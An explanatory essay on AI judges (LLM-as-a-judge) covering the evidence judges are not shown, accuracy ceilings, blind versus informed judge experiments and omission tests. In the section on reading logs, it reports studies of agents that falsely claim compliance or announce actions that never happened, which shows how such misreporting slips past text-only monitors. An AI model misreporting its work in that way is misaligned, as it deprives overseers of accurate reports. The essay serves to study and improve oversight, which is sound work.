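# Evidence that AI judges cannot see, and how oversight can collect and use it

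## What does an AI judge see, and what is left out?

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores or criticises the output of an AI system. Researchers usually call this practice LLM-as-a-judge. The output might be a chatbot's answer, a summary, a piece of code, or the work of an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, to train them and to help decide whether to release them, so a fault that the judge misses can affect all three.

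An AI judge can miss a fault because it reasons badly about the material it has, or because the evidence of the fault never reached it. Missing evidence is the easier problem to overlook, since a verdict reached without it can look sensible.

### How a judge works

In its basic form, an AI judge is a language model with a prompt. A typical prompt, from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), contains instructions followed by a user's question and two answers to it. The instructions are to act impartially, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes an explanation and then names the better answer or declares a tie. Other prompts are for scoring a single answer, such as a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that requires step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number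 from 1 to 10.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric that states the criteria, a reference answer that shows what a correct response looks like, a source document to check a summary against, or a log of an agent's actions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that, beyond a number or a preference, a judge may return an explanation of its score and suggestions for improvement, which in practice are often a list of faults.

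You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item under judgment, C is whatever context the developer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic setting, x and C are the only evidence specific to the case. The model also has general knowledge from its training, which may help it recognise a false statement about chemistry but won't include what a company's database recorded yesterday.

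A judge's designers choose what goes into C, and they often include little. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), general-purpose judges receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or reference. Judges that check summaries or answers based on retrieved documents usually receive the source text too. But standard templates have no slot for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the policy the model had to follow, or the tools it called. A judge built from such a template has to decide whether a reply is good without knowing the rules that governed it.

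### Why developers use judges, and how widely

People use AI judges mainly because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics are cheap, but many of them count the words an output shares with a reference text, which works poorly when a question has many good answers.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared grades from a GPT-4.1 judge and from non-experts against expert grades. The judge's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on school essays and 1.5 points lower on biology answers, though the biology difference could be chance. The team estimated that the judge used less than a thousandth of the time and money that the human graders did. The accuracy comparison is only a pilot because it had three human graders per task, but the judge would still save time and money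 even if the team's estimate were well off.

AI judges are now common. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents already in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 52% used AI judges and 74% used human checks. The sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own professional networks. Every team they interviewed that used an AI judge also had people review some outputs. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and the team spot-checked a random share of the rest.

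Research has grown quickly too. In their review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Outside healthcare, You and colleagues describe how verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning and as filters on synthetic training data, where there are too many items for people to read each one.

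### Agreement with people is not the same as finding defects

AI judges gained acceptance largely because they agreed with human raters. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) cites an influential early result from the MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Across 13 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

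Agreement is the share of items on which the judge and human raters give the same verdict. People responsible for safety or quality usually want to know recall, the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. High agreement doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose human raters correctly label 95 replies as sound and 5 as defective. A judge that passes all 100 has 95% agreement with the raters but zero recall, because it finds none of the defects.

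Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it passes. A judge that passes everything scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

Less extreme versions of the problem occur in practice. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe two judges that their team at Meta tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained safety violations. For comparison, the last row below adds a judge that passes every response.

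| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | Sound responses wrongly flagged (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Plain accuracy, which here means agreement with the correct labels, ranks the three judges in reverse order of their usefulness for finding violations. Judge B scores higher than Judge A despite missing 16 more violations, and the useless judge scores highest. Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although a missed violation may do far more harm than an unnecessary review.

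Some researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The judge in the 100-reply example would have a kappa of zero. One healthcare study in the review by Li and colleagues had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. Such a gap can occur when one rating is much more common than the others.

A judge of software patches can have high recall and still accept many invalid patches if recall measures only the share of valid patches it accepts. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports recall of 0.93 in this sense, but the published counts imply that the judge caught only about 70% of the invalid patches. Of its 25 errors, 22 were invalid patches that it accepted. Most of those 22 were hard cases on which the human raters had also disagreed at first.

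The direction of a judge's errors matters even when there are few. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and both disagreements were real matches that the judge rejected. The researchers then checked every match the judge accepted across the whole evaluation and found one mistake. This check is good evidence about false acceptances, but it doesn't show how many real matches the judge rejected.

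All of these measures depend on human labels, which may be poor. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that correlation with human ratings proves little when the raters worked from vague or inconsistent instructions. Raters who read only what the judge read can also miss the same defect as the judge, for the same reason, and the measures then count this shared miss as agreement.

### Three kinds of missing evidence

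Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. One customer writes that her new table has a cracked leg. The agent replies that it has refunded the delivery charge and that a replacement leg will arrive by Friday. An AI judge reads her message and the reply, finds the reply polite, specific and complete, and passes it. Three kinds of evidence could show that the judge should have failed the reply.

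**Withheld evidence** exists on record, but nobody gave it to the judge. In the shop's case, the payment log shows that no refund went through. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, similarly distinguishes an agent's transcript from its outcome. A transcript can end with the agent announcing that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. You et al. list other evidence that a judge's input commonly lacks, including workspace files, the results of running code and live web pages.

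**Unrecorded evidence** exists only in people's heads. The shop's warehouse staff know that this supplier takes a fortnight to send spare legs, whatever the stock system predicts. They would see at once that the Friday promise was unrealistic, but a judge with access to every file the shop owns would have no reason to doubt it.

**Evidence not yet produced** arises only when a person uses or experiences the output. The customer thinks the reply means she must fit the leg herself, so she sends the whole table back instead. Until she reads the reply, her misunderstanding isn't recorded anywhere or known to anyone.

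Real deployments run into this last problem regularly. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had built an agent for insurance approvals, and learned how well it worked only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or hold-ups for patients. The same problem affects safety testing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run influence campaigns. The model scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. (The test also appeared to have hit its ceiling.) A judge reading those transcripts could not see whether the campaigns would have changed real people's minds.

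Evidence can move between the categories. Once the customer explains her return and the shop logs the explanation, her reaction is on record. If the shop then omits that record when it judges the next such reply, it is withholding the evidence.

### Access and ability

Evidence is *structurally inaccessible* to a judge when no greater skill could derive it from the input the judge has. One way to test for this is to imagine two situations that produce an identical input but deserve different verdicts. In one, the shop's refund went through; in the other, it failed. The customer's message and the agent's reply are the same, word for word, in both. A judge that reads only those words has nothing by which to tell the situations apart, so any settled verdict is wrong in one of them. (The next section gives the proof that ability cannot replace access.)

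The judge can still guess, and may often be right. If 99 in 100 announced refunds go through, a judge that passes them all will be right 99% of the time. But it can't identify the customer who never got her money, which is what the check was meant to do.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from a public collection of answers whose errors human annotators had marked. A user asked how much it costs, on average, to add a second storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure. The researchers showed a judge the answer alone three times, and each time it found no error, since the reply would have been appropriate if the passages had lacked a figure. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. They call a judge without the material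 that the output had to be consistent with a *blind judge*, and the same judge with that material an *informed judge*. Since the model, instructions and scoring stay fixed, a consistent difference between the two points to the evidence rather than the judge's skill.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a legal paper on AI oversight, similarly argues that records cannot establish a finding if its truth depends on content they lack. The paper claims only that this content is necessary. Records that include it may still be untruthful, or people may read them poorly.

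How well a judge uses the evidence it receives depends on its ability. If the shop attaches the payment log and the judge still passes the reply, the judge had the evidence and failed to use it. A later section documents such mistakes. A stronger model or a clearer rubric may fix them, but neither will help a judge that never received the log.

Evidence is structurally inaccessible only relative to a particular input, so changing the input can make it accessible. In a sample refund case from Anthropic's guide, the judge checks that the agent's reply is based on the results of a policy lookup, while ordinary code checks whether the refund went through. The guide also suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. This is sensible, but it depends on the judge noticing that information is missing, and nothing in the house-extension answer hinted that any was.

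A more ambitious approach is to let the judge gather evidence itself. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that retrieve documents, rerun code or query a database before they decide. Among the 134 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only 6 supplied the judge with retrieved evidence. A judge that can search the shop's systems could find the missing refund, but it could not learn about the slow supplier there until somebody had asked the warehouse staff and written down the answer. Nor could it find evidence of the customer's misreading until she, or someone like her, had read the reply.

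## Can a stronger judge make up for evidence it was not shown?

When a judge is not shown some of the evidence, the input it does receive limits how accurate it can be, and no model can exceed that limit. The same is true of human reviewers. Finding out how low the limit is in practice takes experiments.

### Why identical inputs limit accuracy

Suppose the furniture shop's agent sends 100 customers the same reply to the same complaint, announcing a refund. For 60 of them the refund went through, and for the other 40 it failed. A judge reads the complaint and the reply, but nobody gives it the payment log. The argument runs as follows:

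1. The judge's verdict depends only on what it reads, plus perhaps some randomness.
2. It reads the same words all 100 times, so it has the same probability of passing each reply. Call that probability p.
3. It is right about a sound reply with probability p, and right about a faulty one with probability 1 − p.
4. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest when p = 1, where it equals 0.6.

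So the best any judge can do is pass every reply and be right 60% of the time. A judge that passes 60% of the replies at random, to match the true rate, is right only 52% of the time.

Stricter instructions don't help. They lower p, so the judge catches more of the failed refunds, but it also wrongly flags more of the good ones. It flags both at the same rate, so balanced accuracy is 0.5 for every value of p.

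Most judges see many different inputs, and the general formula adds up the best result for each:

best accuracy = Σₓ max( P(acceptable, x), P(unacceptable, x) )

Here P(acceptable, x) is the probability that the judge receives input x and that the output is in fact acceptable. For each input, the ideal judge picks whichever verdict is more often right.

Suppose the agent also sends 100 replies about opening hours, and the judge has the correct hours in its prompt. A perfect reader gets all of these right, so they contribute 0.50 to the sum. The refund replies contribute the larger of 60/200 and 40/200, which is 0.30, so the ceiling for the whole batch is 80%. If a weak judge scores 70%, a better model could gain up to 10 points by reading the opening hours properly, but the remaining 20 points require the payment log.

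Attaching the log splits the one refund input into two, and the ceiling rises to 100%. Extra evidence can never lower the ceiling, because an ideal judge could always ignore it. (Real judges often don't, which is a problem of its own.)

This argument is hard to apply in practice because real inputs rarely match word for word. An agent whose refund call failed might write a slightly vaguer reply, and a strong judge might learn to notice. Because the inputs then differ, the formula counts them separately, and the ceiling is higher than 60%. How much higher depends on how much the hidden fact affects the text. The judge's score alone isn't enough to determine this, because a judge stuck at 60% may have reached the ceiling or may be missing clues in the text.

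### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a general version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. It concerns chains in which each step depends only on the one before. Let W be the facts that the output had to respect, X the judge's input and V its verdict. If the facts can affect the verdict only through the input, so that W → X → V, then

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, processing an input can lose information about the facts but cannot add any. Before anyone checks, the outcome of the refund in the example has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, slightly less than a fair coin toss. The identical replies remove none of this uncertainty, so a verdict that depends only on them cannot remove any either. A longer chain of reasoning or a vote among ten judges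 adds no information about the outcome, because it only processes X further.

The inequality holds only if X includes all the information the judge has about the facts, including anything it finds by searching the shop's systems or learned in training.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a standard for what a judge needs. The judge's input must differ between any two situations that call for different verdicts, but it can be the same for situations that call for the same verdict. A judge can therefore do well with much less than the full evidence. In one test on 166 answers to questions, they gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text, with slightly more false alarms.

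### The same judge with and without the source

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues compared blind and informed judges on public collections of outputs whose faults are already known. They used three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini Flash.

In one test, the judges had to quote the errors in 300 answers from RAGTruth, the collection that supplied the house-extension example. The researchers scored the quotations by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and most of the passages it quotes are errors. In another test, the judges decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims.

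| Test | Blind judges | Informed judges |
|---|---|---|
| Locating errors in answers (F1) | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Deciding whether a claim has support (balanced accuracy) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

On both tests, the lowest-scoring judge with the evidence beat the highest-scoring judge without it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three judges, scored 0.217 on the first test without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. On the second test, the three judges without the evidence scored within 0.022 of one another and not far above chance.

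The house-extension reply passed because it looked fine, but most blind verdicts in this study made the opposite mistake of flagging correct text. The researchers had told the judges which kinds of defect to look for, and without the source, the judges flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that had no errors. On a collection of news summaries, a blind Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 93% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. When it could see the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer errors. A judge without evidence has to guess, and whether it guesses that text is right or wrong seems to depend heavily on the prompt.

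The researchers also added a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer, to catch more errors from the blind input. Recall instead fell from 0.65 to 0.30, because most of the errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

If missing evidence explains the gap, supplying the source should help most with errors that a judge cannot detect from the output alone. To test this, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for each one lies, before scoring any of them. Supplying the source raised recall by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The correlation across all 49 types was 0.65, but excluding two sets of translations out of English lowers it to 0.58, below the threshold the team had set.

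The source didn't always help much. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. The judge had the evidence in these cases but apparently couldn't use it.

The two tests in the table are the most reliable. In some of the others, a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint matched a known error. In one such comparison, showing the judge the source raised recall by 26 points under a generous matching rule but lowered it by 3 points under a strict one.

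### When a system acts on a blind judge's feedback

Developers often send a judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the output and ask it to revise. A judge that was not shown the relevant evidence can do more damage this way than by only scoring the output, because the model may change parts that were correct.

Kumar and colleagues measured this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. The model that had written each response revised it once, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the new versions met. They ran the same procedure on question answering and arithmetic.

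| | Instruction requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After feedback from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After "just revise", with no feedback | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After feedback from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an exact report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, blind feedback was much worse than none. The model fixed about as many unmet requirements with it as without it (90 compared with 98), but broke 331 that it had previously met, compared with 56 without feedback. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 as a side effect of other edits. In a three-round run on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

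The comparison with "just revise" makes sense because the revising model could still read the instruction, which the judge could not see. Without feedback, the model could reread the requirements and fix what it had missed, whereas the blind judge's complaints led it to try to fix faults that often weren't there.

Only the instruction task supports the finding that blind feedback is worse than no feedback. On question answering, the two did about equally badly. On arithmetic, blind feedback did far better than "just revise", which led the model to change many correct solutions. Blind feedback left the system worse off than no revision on two of the three tasks, and on arithmetic the loss could be due to chance.

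That task is also unusual because the blind judge saw only the response, not the instruction it was supposed to follow. Few deployed judges are given so little information. The arithmetic judge likewise didn't see the problem. The researchers therefore ran a more realistic version, in which the judge saw the user's request with the requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt. Acting on this judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, leaving it about 14 points below "just revise". Two repeats gave nearly the same loss. The question-answering test was also realistic, since the judge saw the question and lacked only the source.

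A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also lowered results on all three tasks when blind, though the arithmetic loss could again be due to chance. When informed, it raised results on all three by 6 to 16 points, whereas the informed Gemini judge had produced small gains on two tasks and a small loss on arithmetic. Blind feedback was therefore harmful with both judges, while the benefit of informed feedback varied with the judge's ability.

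The study's team wrote down its predictions in advance, split them into 83 clauses, and tested 81. Only 32 met the bar the team had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The failures include every prediction that used an information-theoretic quantity to forecast results for individual items. The theory implies that a ceiling exists, but it has so far been little use for predicting which outputs a judge will get wrong. All three authors work at the company Hosho. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them, and no person checked the scoring decisions.

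I don't expect these problems to overturn the main contrast, which appeared on several collections and with all three judges. But three judges with similar blind scores aren't enough to establish how high a blind judge could score.

### Reading the reply and reading the log

Sometimes the hidden fact is how an AI agent did its work. An auditor might tell an agent to open fifty files one at a time. The agent agrees, runs a single command that summarises all fifty, and reports that it has finished. Its report may look the same as one from an agent that obeyed, but the log of its tool calls shows one command instead of fifty separate file reads.

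In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested if people could tell from the text whether an agent had complied. Ten volunteers without special expertise sorted 29 sessions into genuine, partial and false compliance. Shin excluded one volunteer from the main result because that person had information about the tool calls. The majority of the other nine recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had genuinely complied. The nine also agreed poorly with one another (kappa = 0.13).

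Six language models read the same 29 texts and were right 40–53% of the time on average, with a best score of 60%. A judge that called every session compliant would have scored 52%, because 15 of the 29 sessions were compliant. Shin's baseline of 33%, the score expected from random guessing among three labels, is therefore too low. With so few sessions, the best score is only two or three correct answers above 52%.

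The human result is also weaker than "0 of 15" sounds. Raters who suspected every agent of cheating would get the same score, since they would be right about every session in which the agent cheated. We also need the raters' results on the other 14 sessions to know whether they could tell the sessions with cheating from the rest.

Scoring from the tool-call log did far better, with at least 95% accuracy and a kappa above 0.80 against human reference labels (Shin's results section gives only these minimums). The comparison is partly circular, because the study defines compliance from the log, as the share of files that the agent opened individually. High agreement therefore mainly shows that the scoring program counts tool calls correctly. That is good enough for this question, since whether an agent opened each file is a fact about its tool calls.

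Shin also offers a proof that no observer, human or machine, could detect the gap from text. It uses the data-processing inequality and defines

D = B − E[B | Y]

where B is what the agent did, Y is its text and E[B | Y] is the best prediction of its behaviour from that text. The proof concludes that no reading of Y gives any information about D. But D is by definition the part of the behaviour left over after the text has predicted all it can. The proof also assumes that this remainder is statistically independent of the text. If agents that skip steps tend to write shorter reports, a judge could learn to use that clue without contradicting the proof. So the mathematics doesn't establish that text is useless, and 29 sessions are too few to show how useful it is. The study does give a clear example of withheld evidence that would settle the matter cheaply.

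### Can general knowledge fill the gap?

The best objection to the ceiling argument is that a strong judge may have already learned from its training data what it was not shown. A judge familiar with building costs, for example, might have doubted that three passages on adding a storey contained no usable figure. For facts of this kind, a stronger model can have more evidence than a weaker one.

Kumar and colleagues asked two models 500 questions with and without the relevant source material. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% correctly and the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45%. With the material, the scores rose to 93% and 95%. Seeing the material raised the stronger model's score by 50 percentage points, much more than the 13-point lead its background knowledge gave it over the weaker model.

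Newer models may make up for more of the missing evidence when the facts are public and stable. The judge still has to get private or recent facts, such as yesterday's failed refund, from another source.

A judge's own beliefs can also mislead it. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave a blind judge either an answer alone or an answer with its question. The judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suspect that the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and mark down any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

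*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's beliefs conflict with the evidence in its prompt. The study took questions with known answers, replaced the reference answer with a false one, and told 13 judges to mark responses against it. A judge that followed its instructions would accept a response that matched the false reference, but many did not. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement happened to match what a judge already believed, which suggests that the judges understood the task but relied on their own knowledge over the reference.

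GPT-5, the strongest judge in the test, lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions, so overriding the reference may be largely a problem of older models. Some larger models still did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The false references may make the judges look worse than they would in practice, since a judge that rejects a false statement is right about the facts. Overriding the reference matters when the supplied evidence is correct and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

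A more capable judge also does better when the input contains indirect clues. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement. GPT-5.5 still caught 46 of 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and the smaller Gemma 4 26B 31. The judges seem to have treated close resemblance between two documents as a sign of replacement. This is usually a good clue for such standards, but each judge also flagged 6 to 9 of 48 older documents that were still in force.

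### When more input makes a judge worse

Extra information often made the judges in these studies perform worse, though it would never hurt an ideal judge. The clearest example is reference answers, which many developers already have and might reasonably add to a judge's prompt.

Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on news summaries, giving it the article, a human-written summary, both, or neither. The article alone raised balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, and the human summary alone did not help. Adding the human summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy to 0.618, because the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. The addition also erased 82% of the article's gain in precision, the share of the judge's complaints that are correct.

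The likely reason is that an article has many good summaries. A sentence can be faithful to the article but absent from the human summary, and a judge that compares the two summaries will call it unsupported. Comparing two short texts is also easier than searching a long article, which may be why the judge relied on the reference when it had both. The researchers didn't test that explanation directly.

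Reference answers helped when a question had one correct answer. On a question-answering set, a judge with the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge with the source material. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) found a similar benefit in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. Their judges rated known right and wrong answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers was 1.59 points when the judges didn't have the correct answer and 3.30 points when they did.

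Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues attached material from a different question, false alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points.

Other people's opinions can also shift a rating. Guerra and colleagues studied this because developers increasingly use groups of agents that discuss a question before one of them answers, and a judge may see the whole discussion. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each judge rated the same answer twice, once by itself and once alongside the views of six named people. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Since the answer didn't change, any consistent difference in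 the ratings came from the judge.

On one benchmark of common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed. The analysis doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the six, so it can't show whether a judge was following them or reacting against them. Most of the judges were small, the two from OpenAI rated only this benchmark, and the discussions were artificial. Still, two teams could reach different conclusions about the same system because only one let its judge read the discussion.

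An incomplete record may be the most worrying kind of extra input, because it looks like what the judge needs. In the test of outdated citations, Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a line from a register of replacements. When the register was complete, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, and false alarms fell. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so the register listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The judges could still see both documents.

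| Judge | Caught from the documents alone (of 24) | With the incomplete register | With a warning that the register was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the register than without it. In most misses, the judge passed the answer without comment. A second random choice of deletions gave the same pattern. This is a small test of one kind of error in one collection, but the judges include recent and capable models, and the losses are large.

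Even a true statement in the register could cause the drop. When Shah and colleagues changed the line to "no replacement recorded", the judges caught only 6, 10, 11 and 0 of the 24, in the order of the table. Such a line reads the same whether no replacement exists or somebody forgot to enter one, so the judge has to decide how far to trust the missing entry as evidence that there was no replacement.

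When warned that the register had gaps, three of the four judges again caught most of the cases the gaps had caused them to miss, but they also raised false alarms again. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that were still in force, the same number as with no register. The judges had apparently stopped relying on the register, including the entries that were correct.

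## What do AI judges miss even when the evidence is in front of them?

The weakest judge that Kumar and colleagues tested with the source document in its prompt reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.775 at checking claims. Researchers usually study such misses by damaging a sound output in one known way and seeing whether the judge marks it down.

An AI judge can miss a fault because the model isn't capable enough, because the rubric doesn't cover the fault, or because the judge was in fact missing some input. Each cause needs a different fix.

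### Planted faults in general

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five judges that were popular at the time on 2,400 answers damaged in 22 ways. On average, the judges missed more than half of the damage. Some types of damage were much harder to detect than others. Claude 3 Opus failed to lower its score for 35% of answers with wrong units, 75% of those with a wrong name or other entity, and 79% of those made less comprehensive.

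Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still miss a lot. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On chat conversations scored from 1 to 10, the two judges lowered their scores for 63–69% of the damaged items. On school maths solutions, they caught only 41–68% of the damaged ones, even though they were 96–98% accurate on the originals.

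One language model created the damage and another checked it, so a few of these misses may involve changes too slight to deserve a lower mark. Switching the model that created the damage changed the detection rate by 7.5 points on average.

Long outputs are harder for AI judges to assess. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. The team built 472 pairs, each an original and a copy with one planted fault, and two annotators checked every pair. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

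| Judge | Faults in reasoning steps | Faults in tool use | Faults in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best of all 14 judges | 45.7% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

These judges often gave a damaged version the same mark as the original or a higher one. A tie counts as a miss here, so a judge that gave everything the same mark would score zero, and chance is not 50%.

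The records of the agents' steps included what the tools had returned, so missing input probably doesn't explain the results in the first two columns. Judges seem to miss faults partly because one bad step is hard to spot in a long record. When the judge scored individual steps instead of the whole record, GPT-5.4 rose from 37% to 56% on reasoning faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24% to 55%. Judging the whole output worked better for faults that depend on context, such as a report that drifts away from the question. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of fault probably needs to run both checks.

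### Omissions

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. An AI judge then checks the note against the transcript for errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges notice when the note leaves something out.

The team first needed notes that were missing a known fact, so they used language models to list the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained them, and then removed one. Doctors' own notes from public collections were unsuitable because all 98 that the team audited differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered. The main test had 293 notes with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, each paired with the same note without the error.

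The team tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. For each pair, they checked whether the flawed note got a lower score than the sound one, counting a tie as half. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.50 is chance.

Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge can look up an added sentence in the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to look up. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine in which models compared two versions of a document side by side and were far better at finding insertions than deletions.

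In real use, the judge has to decide from one note, without a sound version to compare it with. The team tried five kinds of remedy. The table gives one example of each, followed by the two methods that worked better.

| Change to the judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | 9.6% → 40.3% | 8.9% → 31.8% |
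| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | 40.3% → 4.7% | 31.8% → 5.7% |
| Ask eight times and average | 4.7% → 8.3% | 5.7% → 6.5% |
| Reword the prompt to request omissions | 16.4% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Let a program optimise the prompt | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |
| List the facts, then check each one (several calls) | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts, then check each one (one call with room to reason) | 36.9% | 6.2% |

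Asking about completeness mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, including complete ones. Of the five remedies, only rewording the prompt caught more omissions without raising more false alarms. The team tested this on its own production judge, whose prompt had included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, but adding an explicit instruction to report omissions did. The judge still flagged one in eight complete notes.

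The methods that worked replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones. In the version with several calls, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step grades how serious each omission would be, and the judge then decides whether each fact is in the note. If any critical fact is missing, the system flags the note and names the fact.

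The single-call version came from an early run of the prompt optimiser. Its prompt told the judge to list the facts and check them, but the standard settings gave the model no reasoning budget and a short answer limit, so it couldn't carry out the procedure and the prompt looked useless. With room to reason, the same prompt caught more omissions than any other method at a tolerable rate of false alarms. It cost about a tenth as much as the longer procedure ($0.046 a note against $0.45). It flags a note only by giving it a low score, so someone still has to work out what is missing.

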